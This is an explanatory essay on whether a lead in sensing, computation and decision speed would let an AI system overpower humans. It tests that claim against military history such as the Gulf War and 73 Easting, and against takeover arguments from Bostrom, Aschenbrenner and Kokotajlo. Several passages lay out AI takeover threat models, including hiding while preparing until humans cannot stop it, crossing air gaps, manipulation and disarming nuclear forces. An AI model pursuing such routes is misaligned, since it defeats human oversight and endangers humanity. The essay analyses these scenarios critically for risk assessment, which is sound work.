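# Does a large information advantage make an AI system decisively powerful against humans?

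## What an information advantage is, and what would count as decisive power

One side in a conflict has an information advantage when it gathers more information than its opponent, processes it better and acts on it sooner. Since the early 1990s, military scholars have argued over how much this advantage matters. Some credit superior sensors and guided weapons for the most lopsided victories of recent decades, while others credit the winners' skill and the losers' mistakes. Some writers on AI risk make a similar claim, expecting that an AI system could overpower people if it saw more, computed more and decided faster than they did. The feared result is an AI takeover, in which one AI system, or several together, gains control over humanity's future against human wishes.

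The Allied campaign in North Africa, from November 1942 to May 1943, came fairly close to a war in which one side sees nearly everything and the other sees little. British codebreakers were reading German radio traffic and passing on the results under the name Ultra. *Dominant Battlespace Awareness III*, a 1997 study of the campaign by the consultancy Booz-Allen & Hamilton for the Pentagon, concluded that no enemy movement escaped the Allies once they held the air. Ultra gave the Allies the times and places of Axis supply shipments. They cut the supply lines, and the Axis commanders never worked out how they were doing it.

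The Allies won and took more than 125,000 German prisoners. But they needed six months, including a winter pause from December to February, and the Germans badly beat inexperienced American troops at Kasserine Pass. The campaign is an imperfect test of an information advantage, because German battlefield intelligence was accurate and usually close to real time, so the Allied lead lay mostly in the wider picture. That lead still decided much of the outcome, mainly by depriving the German army of fuel, but it didn't prevent the defeat at Kasserine.

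### The four parts of the advantage

"Information advantage" lumps together sensing, computation, prediction and speed of decision. A side can lead in one and trail in another.

Sensing is the plainest kind of information advantage. A poker player who can see the other hands in a mirror has a sensing advantage, and can still lose with bad cards. Eisenhower ordered daily reconnaissance flights over North Africa, which gave the Allies the same kind of advantage. Analysts often treat sensing as a contest between a finder, who tries to locate targets, and a hider, who tries to avoid being located. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), from the research organisation RAND, lists hiding against finding as one of the four. AI can also help the hider. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the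 most expendable*, the RAND team imagines "fog of war machines", software that directs swarms of decoys, sends out fake radio traffic and times troop movements for the gaps between satellites. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, had already judged that misdirection was beating the all-seeing view that American planners had hoped AI would give them.

Computation turns what the sensors collect into something usable. A navigation app, for example, turns position reports from thousands of phones into a traffic map that helps a driver. Ultra is the military example. Anyone with a receiver in range could pick up the German signals, so the advantage lay in decrypting them. Much of the modern work is information fusion, which combines data from many sensors into one estimate of what is where. Grossman (2026) uses the term "analytic superiority" for a lead in collecting data, building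 models from it and putting them into military systems, while denying the enemy the same. An AI system would presumably be strongest in computation, but that would not make it strong in sensing. A system in a data centre might out-compute every staff officer and still have less information about a particular hillside than a shepherd who works there.

An information advantage can also lie in prediction. A goalkeeper who has studied a striker's past penalties can dive before the ball moves. The Booz-Allen consultants distinguished prediction from sensing. They defined battlespace awareness as roughly 90 per cent visibility of both sides' forces and the surroundings, mainly their locations. Battlespace knowledge, a stricter standard, required 95 per cent confidence about where the enemy would be and when, together with the ability to act on it first. Prediction also has a limit that sensing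 lacks, since a striker who picks a corner at random leaves the goalkeeper no pattern to study. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that opponents in war likewise learn to avoid being predictable (game theorists call this a mixed strategy), and that even a perfect intelligence will lose to them a fair share of the time.

Speed of decision is how quickly someone acts after learning something. A driver who brakes half a second sooner may avoid a crash, even without better eyesight or a better car. Warships carry guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically, because a missile might arrive before the crew could agree to shoot. Some writers think speed will matter far more than the other parts of an information advantage. *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) predicts that any military that insists on keeping humans in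 the loop, or even supervising from outside it, will lose. Weisiger accepts that machines will decide faster but doubts that this alone would be decisive, for reasons that concern ammunition and factories more than thinking.

Official usage is looser. The U.S. Army's *ADP 3-13, Information* (2023), the Army's first doctrine publication devoted to the subject, defines the term to cover any use, protection or exploitation of information that helps a force reach its goals "more effectively than enemies and adversaries do". An army with an information advantage in this sense is by definition doing better than its enemy, so nobody could use the term to find out whether seeing more leads to doing better. The narrower meaning leaves that question open. *ADP 3-13* also cautions that such advantages are often temporary and shift as the enemy adapts.

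### From seeing to controlling

The *Unit of Action KPP Analysis*, a U.S. Army study of requirements for a planned family of networked combat vehicles, found that situational awareness had a significant effect on the outcome of battles. But a significant effect does not guarantee victory. An argument that information wins has to show that the side with the advantage can observe the target, identify it, decide what to do, reach it, destroy or disable it, and then control what remains. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

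Observation fails when the target is hidden. A thermal sight can pick out an exposed tank at great distance, at night or through a sandstorm. But it cannot detect a tank whose crew has properly concealed it below ground level, as the military scholar Stephen Biddle points out in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the main statement of the case for skill over technology. Identification is a separate problem, because an object that a sensor detects may be a fake. In North Africa the Germans fitted field cars with cardboard and wood to make them look like heavy tanks. *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2019) includes identification as a separate factor in the mathematics of attrition. It treats the ability to pick out live enemy units, and not waste fire on anything else, as distinct from how many shooters a side has and how deadly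 each one is.

A side can observe and identify correctly and still decide badly. Booz-Allen's list of information the Allies never sought includes confirmation of the Ultra intelligence they received before Kasserine, which a cleverer staff would presumably have requested. Other decisions remain risky however clever the planner is. Weisiger's example is the German attack on France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If the French and British generals had realized sooner and moved forces toward the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Weisiger argues that a superhuman planner might have found the same plan, but that it would still have been a gamble.

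An attacker needs roads, fuel, suitable weather and access to reach a target. The Allies knew a great deal about the Axis forces in Tunisia in January 1943 but could not get at them through the winter. For an AI system working through computer networks, the equivalent obstacle is the air gap, the practice of keeping a critical machine physically disconnected from outside networks. Weisiger holds that an AI would have no reliable way around one. Air gaps can still be crossed, as when the Stuxnet worm got into isolated control systems at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably on portable drives. They hinder attackers, who must depend on somebody carrying something across, but do not rule out an attack.

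An attacker can see a target plainly and still fail to destroy it. Biddle notes that a round from a modern 120 mm tank gun will go through a heap of loose sand and the tank behind it, but not through enough solid earth to harm a dug-in tank. The rate at which factories replace losses also limits what even a brilliantly directed force can do, according to Weisiger, because firepower between well-armed opponents is so heavy that no weapon lasts long at the front.

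Control is the link that arguments about technology most often leave out. The United States had ample military capacity in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose its preferred form of government on either. Weisiger suspects AI might make control harder, because people may resist a message more stubbornly if they believe it is machine-made propaganda.

Suppose that each of the six links in the chain holds nine times in ten, independently of the rest. All six then hold together about 53 per cent of the time, and making observation perfect raises that only to 59 per cent. Real links are not independent, and the dependence favours the better-informed side. Good computation improves both identification and decision, and knowing the enemy's timetable makes him easier to reach. An attacker who can recover from a failure may also try again. This rough arithmetic therefore does not refute the claim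 that an information advantage is decisive, but anyone who makes the claim needs to explain what happens at the later links as well as the first.

### Three meanings of "decisive"

People who call an advantage decisive may mean that it lets its holder win battles with few losses, disarm a state, or keep a population or all of humanity under control. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

The usual measure of victory with few losses is the loss-exchange ratio, which is the losses a side inflicts divided by the losses it suffers. An army that destroys fifty tanks and loses ten has a ratio of five. The ratio describes the fighting, but a side with a high ratio can still lose the war. For example, France inflicted heavier losses than it took in Indochina but withdrew in 1954.

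Disarming a state means removing its ability to hit back, and against a nuclear power that leaves almost no room for error. Take a country with 100 hidden launchers, and an attacker who finds and destroys each one with 95 per cent reliability. By the standards of any battle that would be a triumph. On average five launchers survive, and the chance of getting all of them is about 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent reliability it is still only 37 per cent. (This treats every launcher as a separate gamble. A flaw common to them all, in the command network for example, would change the sum completely.)

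Keeping control is different again, because it has no end date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that this depends on the world the leader faces, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer everyone in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future attack. An AI system that killed tens of millions of people and was itself destroyed would have caused a catastrophe without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage, so evidence that an AI system could not take over is not necessarily evidence that it is safe.

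Writers often treat evidence that an advantage brings easy victory as if it also showed that the advantage brings permanent control. The clearest example is Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It begins with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition routed Iraq's army with very few losses, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead. A few paragraphs later, it describes the advantage as "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent", with better sensors to find the quietest submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage the missiles. Further on, it describes a dictator with superintelligence who commands robot police, has near-perfect lie detection and can never be overthrown.

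Aschenbrenner proposes a mechanism at each step, so this is more than a play on words. But the history supports only the first step. The Gulf War shows that the later steps need not follow, since Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. Those steps rest on forecasts about technology that does not yet exist, and Weisiger forecasts the opposite on the nuclear step. Weisiger argues that no rational government would attempt a disarming strike, which assumes that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them. Aschenbrenner expects that to stop being true, and evidence from tank battles, however one-sided, can't settle which of them is right.

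### The main views

The dispute over armies is about force employment, which is how a force uses its troops and equipment, including its doctrine, tactics, training and coordination. In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle argues that the same new technology can have opposite effects depending on how each side employs its forces.

Three positions matter for the question about AI:

- Seeing and computing more is decisive, a view that in the 1990s went under the name of a "revolution in military affairs", the thesis that information superiority and precision strike would come to decide wars.
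- Force employment is decisive, so that superior technology produces one-sided victories only when skilled troops use it against opponents who make serious mistakes.
- An AI system could win without any information advantage, for instance because people had already handed it the weapons, factories or offices that it needed.

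## The case that seeing and computing more is decisive

### The revolution in military affairs

Soviet officers were among the first to argue that information would decide wars, and they expected to be on the losing side. In the 1970s the Soviet Union planned to overwhelm NATO with superior numbers, sending its divisions forward in successive waves. In response, the United States was developing Assault Breaker, a system in which an airborne radar would track vehicles far behind the front and missiles would release small guided weapons over them. William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress that the aim was to see every high-value target on the battlefield at any time, hit whatever American forces could see and destroy whatever they could hit, according to testimony quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

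Soviet theorists called this combination of sensors, automated command and guided missiles a "reconnaissance-strike complex". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that it threatened both the numbers and the echelons on which Soviet plans relied. Missiles could destroy a second wave of tanks on the road, before it reached the fighting. *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), from the Washington defence research institute CSBA, quotes a 1984 statement by Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff. Ogarkov expected conventional weapons to become at least ten times as destructive, which would make their effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction.

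Andrew Marshall, director of the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon unit that studies long-term military competition, asked a military assistant, Andrew Krepinevich, to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right. *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002), an assessment that had circulated in government since 1992, concluded that they were. It argued that a side with a wide enough "information gap" over its enemy could strike command posts, power grids and key forces all at once, without first fighting through the army in front of them. Krepinevich expected tanks, crewed aircraft and large warships to become less central, because anything big and visible would be easy to destroy.

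Marshall told the Senate in 1995 that armies would mostly destroy each other at a distance instead of closing to fight. He thought early superiority in information might matter as much as air superiority had for the previous sixty or seventy years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* (1995), which reports the testimony, also describes how much faster air attacks had become. The American Eighth Air Force struck about fifty sets of targets in all of 1943, while coalition aircraft hit 150 individual targets on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War. The article suggested that 1,500 in the first hour might soon be possible.

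Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the boldest version of the claim. In an introduction to Libicki and Johnson's *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (1995), he predicted that American forces would pull further ahead of any opponent in understanding "everything of military significance" wherever they fought. He called the network of sensors, command systems and precise weapons a "system of systems". The strategist Edward Luttwak remarks that this merely renamed Ogarkov's idea, which had lacked only the computers. Owens wrote in 1995 that much more analysis was needed before anyone could call the idea right or wrong, but he was surer a year later. In *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (1996), he granted that war would stay chaotic but held that the side that significantly reduced its own confusion relative to its opponent's "will win".

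Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka gave the thesis its best-known name, network-centric warfare, in a 1998 article. Garstka later helped define it as a way of fighting that gets more combat power by connecting sensors, decision makers and shooters, in a definition reproduced in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century*. For example, a ship that detects a target beyond the range of its own missiles can pass the position to a ship within range. Proponents hoped for "lockout", a business term, in which the enemy runs out of useful options much as Betamax did once VHS had won the videotape market. In *War Isn’t A Rational Business*, the Marine colonel T. X. Hammes summarises the prediction as total dominance over enemies so overmatched that they could only submit. Hammes thought the business studies behind it were a poor guide to war.

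In 2002, the Defense Department and Congress were arguing about which aircraft to build. Cebrowski, who was running the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, told a conference that "the real fight is over sensors", according to Nextgov's *DOD still working on change* (2002). Smith was interested in the idea, but complained in *Network-Centric Warfare* that descriptions of the technology didn't explain why it was worth giving up other capabilities to buy it.

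### Why finding becomes the contest

All these writers rely on the same mechanism, which is that guided weapons made it far more valuable to know where a target is. Before guided weapons, knowing a target's location helped only a little in destroying it. Bomber crews in the Second World War often knew exactly which factory they wanted to hit and still missed it with most of their bombs. Guided weapons removed much of that difficulty.

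Finding targets becomes more valuable as weapons become more likely to destroy what they are aimed at. If an army faces 100 tanks, finds a fraction *f* of them, and destroys a fraction *h* of those it finds, it destroys 100 × *f* × *h* tanks. When *h* is 0.05, doubling *f* from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the number destroyed from two to four. When *h* is 0.9, the same improvement raises it from 36 to 72. Once *h* is near 1, a better missile adds almost nothing, so the army has to find more tanks to destroy more, and the tank crews can save themselves only by being harder to find. Krepinevich concluded that war would increasingly become a competition between "hiders" and "finders".

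Guided munitions did improve *h*. CSBA cites an official American estimate, made after the 1991 war, that they were twelve to twenty times as effective as unguided munitions for each target destroyed. The air campaign in that war used more than 230,000 munitions, about 92 per cent of them unguided. The 2003 air campaign against Iraq used fewer than 28,000, about 65 per cent of them guided. These figures imply that both campaigns used roughly 18,000 guided munitions, and that the main change was that the second used some 200,000 fewer unguided ones. The comparison is rough because the campaigns had different aims and lengths, but it fits the theory well.

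Paul Kaminski, who ran weapons buying at the Pentagon in the mid-1990s, explained the theory with chess. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *One Target, One Weapon*, he asks the reader to imagine playing with every piece in view against someone who can see only his own major pieces and a few of your pawns. This is a good analogy for sensing. Ordinary chess shows what better computation can do alone, because a chess program beats every human player even though both sides see the same board and start with the same pieces. An AI opponent in a war might have both advantages. But chess leaves out most of what goes wrong in a war, including units that don't arrive where they are sent and decoys that are mistaken for real weapons.

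The British air defences of the Second World War are a better example of sensing and computation working together, because a quick calculation made radar much more useful. Radar showed controllers where the German bombers were, but they still had to work out where to send fighters to meet them. They did this with a geometrical rule called the "Tizzy angle". Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, report that the rule raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent when the controllers knew the bombers' altitude, and saved several minutes each time.

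An information advantage may also grow as it is used. Owens expected that better reports on the damage from one strike would make the next strike more effective. If the early strikes hit radars and headquarters, the enemy's view of the battle gets worse while the attacker's stays the same. A moderate lead on the first day could then become a very large one by the end of the week. This is the best reason to think that a lead in information could be decisive when an equal lead in armour would not be, since having better armour doesn't weaken the enemy's. For the same reason, a side that depends on its network is a tempting target.

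Martin Libicki's essay in *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* is more careful than Owens's introduction to the book. Libicki asked what American forces would be able to see by about 2008 in a square 200 nautical miles on each side, and expected them to detect large vehicles and their movements in real time. He was less optimistic about seeing everything in fine detail, because one image of the square, sharp enough to show objects ten centimetres across, would take nearly a hundred trillion bytes, or about 20,000 CD-ROMs after compression. Storing that much data is no longer a major obstacle, since a single large hard drive now holds as much as those discs, but sending such images from a moving sensor is still hard.

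Libicki's other limit has held up better. Finding a tank where it should not be is enough to justify destroying it in a war against an army like Iraq's, but in a guerrilla war a sensor may find a pickup truck without showing whether the people in it are armed or hostile. Libicki and his co-editor therefore claimed less than Owens did. They thought the United States could probably stop most armoured invasions across a border, but that a clever enemy would respond by spreading its forces so thinly that expensive missiles would be wasted on them.

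When critics pointed out that enemies adapt, Owens argued that the new technology would let American forces learn and adapt faster than anyone else. Millennium Challenge, a large American war game held in 2002, tested something close to this. The retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded an opposing force based on what Iran was expected to have in 2007. According to CSBA, his opening surprise attack sank sixteen American ships. The side with less technology adapted first, though one war game proves little about a real war.

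Another objection is that people who see the same thing may disagree about what to do. In *War's Coming Digital Fog*, a review of Owens's book on the subject, Schrage (2001) points to financial traders, who have excellent shared data and still take opposite sides of every trade. Schrage also cites a military example from 1994, when two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, while a radar aircraft with a wide view of the area was on duty. A pilot had misidentified the helicopters, the device that should have marked them as friendly apparently didn't work, and the radar crew had seldom trained together. Such failures are a serious problem for Owens's argument, but less of one for the claim about AI. A single system that ran both the radar and the fighters would not have had an unpracticed crew or a dispute between services, though it could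 still have misidentified the helicopters.

Marshall and Krepinevich, who founded the thesis, never thought technology was enough. Krepinevich's main example is the fall of France in 1940. Both armies had aircraft, tanks and radios. The Germans won because they had worked out a new way of using them together, while the French had prepared to fight as they had in the First World War, only more efficiently. Biddle gives most of the credit to skill, and Marshall and Krepinevich are closer to his view than Owens was.

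Interest in these ideas had mostly faded by about 2003, according to CSBA (2011), and at that time no country except the United States could find distant targets and hit them precisely in any part of the world. The thesis had therefore never been tested between equals. CSBA concedes that nobody will really know what mature precision warfare looks like until American forces have changed their weapons, methods and organisation enough to cope with an enemy that has plenty of guided weapons and the networks to aim them. This may matter less for an argument about AI takeover than it did for the Pentagon, because the feared contest is one-sided.

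### The argument from a technological lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness begins its argument with a very one-sided war, the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and months to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. Aschenbrenner puts the dead at 292 for the coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. He counts 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones, a ratio of nearly 100 to 1. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. Half of the advantages he lists helped the coalition see: better sensors, better reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The others are guided munitions, early stealth and better fighter jets.

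Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If military technology did advance ten years per calendar year, a lead of two or three years in AI would become a lead of 20 to 30 years in weapons, which was the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War.

The Gulf War comparison does not support Aschenbrenner's further suggestion that a lead of a few months might be decisive. At the same rate, three months would be worth only two and a half years of weapons development, and the coalition's 1991 tanks would probably not have crushed an army with 1988 tanks. For this claim, Aschenbrenner relies instead on a jump from roughly human-level systems to far superhuman ones that could disable an enemy's forces by hacking, or threaten its leaders with small drone swarms.

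The Gulf War comparison also leaves out the time it takes to produce weapons and learn to use them. The coalition had spent years building and delivering its weapons and training people to use them. A superintelligence that had designed the equivalent of the next thirty years' weapons would at first have only the designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would follow, and could produce billions of drones, and thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He allows that unknown frictions could slow this down. That caution applies most to his claims about nuclear forces, which require sensors that can find both submarines and mobile missile launchers. Whether anyone can build such sensors depends on physics and conditions at sea as much as on intelligence.

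The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a related argument in 2020, when he listed technologies that might matter in a conventional war around 2040. Most of them are hardware, including rifles that aim themselves and swarms of explosive drones. He estimated that a thousand drones, at $10,000 each, would cost about as much as one tank. Yet he expected advances in command and control, together with intelligence and cyber operations, to matter more than everything else on the list combined. His reason, as in the 1990s argument, is that guided weapons can already destroy a target if the attacker knows where it will be when they arrive, so winning depends on finding the enemy first.

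Kokotajlo describes what a big lead of this kind would look like. The losing side would fire missiles at places its enemy had already left. The winner's aircraft would fly through gaps that satellites had found in the loser's air defences, and its spies would be inside the loser's computer networks. Insurgency would be impossible in territory the winner occupied, because cameras would track everything that moved, at least in the important areas.

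The last of these claims is the most doubtful. Libicki's pickup truck problem applies to it, because a record of where everybody goes doesn't show whom they support. Continuous tracking still helps, because it can show that a truck came from a house where a bomb was made. In 2007 the U.S. National Security Agency tried something similar in Iraq with its Real Time Regional Gateway, which combined intercepted signals, satellite images and reports from raids. Grossman and Goldman say it cut the time needed to get information to troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. The system didn't make insurgency impossible. Violence in Iraq fell afterwards, but it is hard to say how much the system contributed, because the United States had also sent more troops and many Sunni tribes had changed sides.

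Kokotajlo thought that AI systems good at design but far from godlike could gain a lead equal to 20 years of ordinary progress, which might let a small group take over the world "conquistador-style". He also said he had no official expertise and would probably delete a third of his list if he became an expert. He considered an AI takeover probable, but thought persuasion, politics and ideology were by far the most likely route.

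### The conquistadors

The reference to conquistadors comes from another argument that Kokotajlo made in 2020. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Kokotajlo reasoned that if such small groups could bring down empires of millions, an AI system might be able to do the same to the modern world without huge numbers and with only a moderate lead in technology and cunning.

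The main objection is that disease explains much of the Spanish success in Mexico and Peru. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed many of its defenders, including the new emperor. An epidemic had probably also killed Atahualpa's father, whose death set off the civil war that divided the Incas just before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo's third case, partly a reply to this objection, is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz in the early sixteenth century from peoples who had long shared Europe's diseases. But Albuquerque took ports rather than empires, so his case proves less than the other two.

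Local allies mattered as much as disease in the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés's 500 Spaniards. The conquest is therefore weaker evidence that better weapons are decisive, but it isn't reassuring, since an AI system could look for allies too.

The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, if they support any claim about information, suggest that predicting an opponent's actions can matter more than observing him. Both emperors had the advantage in sensing. Moctezuma's messengers reported on the Spaniards from the coast onwards, and Atahualpa's scouts followed Pizarro into the mountains, while the invaders knew the country far less well. But the invaders understood the politics better. Cortés learned through his interpreter Malintzin which peoples resented Aztec rule, and Pizarro could follow Cortés's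 example of seizing a ruler, which Atahualpa had probably never heard of. The emperors knew the Spaniards were coming but couldn't predict what they would do.

### Fighting with information or inventing with it

Of these arguments, Nick Bostrom's in *Superintelligence* (2014) depends least on the battlefield. He asks how far ahead the leading AI project would be when its system began to improve itself. If the improvement took decades, rivals could catch up with the leader or copy its work, but if it took days or weeks, the leader might finish before the next project had properly started, and could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom thinks the abilities that would make such a system powerful include strategy, manipulation, hacking and technological research, and a system good enough at improving itself could acquire the ones it lacked. In his takeover scenario, the system hides while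 it prepares, so humans have to find it, and it reveals itself only when they can no longer stop it.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is an obvious test case, and the United States did not try to conquer the world with it. Bostrom suggests that an AI system might be less restrained, because much of what holds human governments back, such as moral objections and fear of a gamble going wrong, might not apply to it. This argument is about motives and leaves open whether the United States could have conquered the world with its small arsenal of the late 1940s if it had tried.

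Much of this writing mixes two claims. The first is that a side can win by using information directly in the fighting, to find targets and coordinate attacks. The second is that a side can win by using intelligence to invent better weapons. Perry, Owens, Libicki, Cebrowski and Garstka all made the first claim. Aschenbrenner relies mainly on the second, but uses the first when he discusses hacking and finding submarines. Bostrom also relies more on invention than on battlefield information, though the manipulation he describes fits neither claim. Kokotajlo combines the two. AI-driven invention produces his 20-year gap, and most of the gap's value comes from better command and intelligence.

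The claims have different weaknesses. An AI system that uses information directly needs no new science and no factories, so it could become dangerous sooner. But it needs forces to direct, and without them it would be harmless even if it could read every satellite image on Earth. A system that invents new technology could in principle create its own forces, but building and testing them takes time and is hard to conceal. We can't use the Gulf War to judge which claim is stronger, because the coalition had both better information and better weapons.

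Grossman and Goldman defend the direct claim in its most recent form and reject much of the other. They deny that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can, gives any advantage in war by itself, and they cite Aschenbrenner when warning officers not to confuse the two. In their view, an adequate model already running in a weapon beats a brilliant one still in the laboratory. They leave open which side would win if one used the most advanced models to support its commanders and logistics, while the other put small, adequate models on its soldiers' phones and linked the phones together.

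They also show how briefly such a lead can last. In 2024 Ukraine gave drones image-recognition software that could hold on to a target after Russian jamming had cut the link to the pilot. By 2025 Russia had regained the advantage with drones on fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed. This is good evidence against the view that the cleverest model wins automatically. It is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner, who doesn't expect the superintelligence to stay in the laboratory and argues that it would keep producing new countermeasures faster than people could respond.

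## The case that skill decides what technology achieves: the 1991 Gulf War

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as a measure of what a technological lead can do. Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* argues instead that winning with so few coalition losses required Iraqi mistakes and coalition skill as well as advanced technology.

### A loss rate that nobody predicted

Biddle asks why the coalition lost so few people, a narrower question than why it won. About 795,000 coalition troops took part and 240 died, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, the usual model of a quick, one-sided victory, was more than ten times as high, and Germany's in the invasions of Poland and France was more than twenty times as high.

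Every published forecast of coalition losses was too high. The best was too high by a factor of three, the next best by a factor of six, and most by a factor of more than ten. Some official projections reportedly missed by a factor of more than 200. The forecasters knew roughly what weapons each side had, but their methods mostly compared numbers and technical qualities and took little account of how well each side would use its equipment.

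Aschenbrenner and others give 292 coalition dead instead of 240, though both figures are tiny compared with the forecasts. The larger figure seems to count only Americans and to include accidents. The Congressional Research Service's *American War and Military Operations Casualties* (2010) gives 147 American battle deaths, and *Civilian Casualties in Persian Gulf War* (2010), a blog page that repeats official figures, lists another 145 Americans who died in accidents, which makes 292. Adding the 47 British, two French and 37 Arab dead listed on the blog page to the American battle deaths gives 233, which is close to Biddle's total.

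### Testing the simple explanations

Iraq had placed 26 divisions of conscript infantry near the Saudi border, with nine better army divisions behind them and eight divisions of its elite Republican Guard further back. After more than five weeks of bombing, the coalition attacked on the ground on 24 February. American Marines drove straight through the defences near the coast while two army corps swung around the Iraqis' western flank. Most of the conscripts surrendered quickly. The Guard and some army divisions moved to block the American VII Corps, which wiped out the blocking force in about 41 hours. Over the campaign, VII Corps destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and had 47 soldiers killed.

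Biddle tested the most popular explanation, that air power had already won the war, against figures from the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an independent study commissioned by the US Air Force. Bombing destroyed about 48 per cent of Iraq's tanks in the theatre but less than 24 per cent of the Republican Guard's. Some 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived. Many of their crews gave up, but at least 600 of the tanks and 600 of the other vehicles belonged to units that certainly fought VII Corps. American crews heard small-arms fire hitting their armour. Some Guard infantry hid until the Americans had driven past, then fired rockets at them from behind.

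In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli ones. At that rate, the 1,200 Iraqi armoured vehicles that fought VII Corps would have destroyed about 160 coalition vehicles, but the whole Iraqi army destroyed only about 40, of which 15 were tanks. (The count of 31 tanks that Aschenbrenner uses seems to include disabled ones.) Biddle admits that the comparison is crude, because other weapons also destroy tanks. It still suggests that something besides bombing cut Iraqi effectiveness to about a quarter of the Arab armies' in 1967.

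Another possible explanation for the low losses is the American M1A1 tank, which had thermal sights, a powerful 120 mm gun, advanced armour and depleted-uranium ammunition. If these features explained the low losses, troops without them should have suffered more. But the two Marine divisions, which fought mainly in M60A1 tanks from the 1960s with none of these features, lost a smaller share of their tanks than the Army did. The comparison isn't perfectly fair because the Marines did not have to fight through the Republican Guard, though they did meet Iraqi armoured divisions that fought back.

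Biddle notes that American units with M1A1s had also fought hundreds of mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert. Their opponent was a resident force with simulated T-72s, the Soviet-designed tank that the Guard used, and it almost always won despite having the worse tank. The resident force practises constantly on the same ground, so these results probably exaggerate what skill could achieve elsewhere, but they show that having the better tank is not enough to win.

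Clever strategy explains little, because the hardest battles were frontal attacks. VII Corps went around the border defences, but then hit the Republican Guard from the direction it expected. Superior numbers don't explain those battles either. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked a Guard brigade of about the same size in prepared positions, which is normally a bad idea. The American brigade destroyed the Iraqi armour in 40 minutes and took no casualties.

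Biddle thinks the remaining explanation, Iraqi incompetence, was essential but not enough by itself. The Israelis in 1967, the British against the Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Royal Marines against Argentine conscripts in 1982 all had much better troops than their enemies, yet each force lost at least ten times as large a share of its soldiers as the coalition did. This is the weakest of his tests, because nobody can measure such gaps in skill precisely, and the argument depends on judging that the gap in 1991 wasn't far wider than the earlier ones.

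Some writers give skill even more credit. Dupuy (1997), in *Technology and the Human Factor in War*, argued that without the air war American forces would have needed more time and suffered more casualties, but that the result would have been "hardly less one-sided". Dupuy rated armies by a "combat effectiveness value", which is the ratio of fighting power implied by a battle's result, divided by the ratio that numbers, weapons and defensive positions would predict. A value of two means that an army did twice as well as predicted. Because the value includes everything the prediction missed, luck, surprise or a mistake in rating the weapons can be mistaken for better troops.

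Dupuy also quotes Rafael Eytan, the Israeli chief of staff, who said after beating Syrian forces in 1982 that the result would have been "absolutely the same" if the two sides had swapped weapons. Biddle (1997) partly agrees in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, a reply to his critics. He suspects that the Iraqis would have lost about as badly with American equipment if they had used it no better than their own. But he doesn't think the coalition could have won with so few losses if both sides had had the weapons of 1967. On this view, the coalition needed very lethal weapons and a large lead in skill, but not necessarily a lead in technology.

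### The Battle of 73 Easting

The best-documented battle of the war is 73 Easting, named after a line on the map of the Iraqi desert. On the afternoon of 26 February, three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, with 68 armoured vehicles, were advancing east through a sandstorm. They had orders to find the Republican Guard's main position and hold it in place for heavier units behind them. At about 4 p.m., a troop under Captain H. R. McMaster ran into the position and attacked at once. With nine tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles, it hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes.

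The three troops overran a brigade. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one Bradley and one soldier to Iraqi fire, and probably a second vehicle to friendly fire. They had kept a tight formation through a long approach over unfamiliar ground, and 182 of their 215 shots hit, at ranges of up to 2,000 metres.

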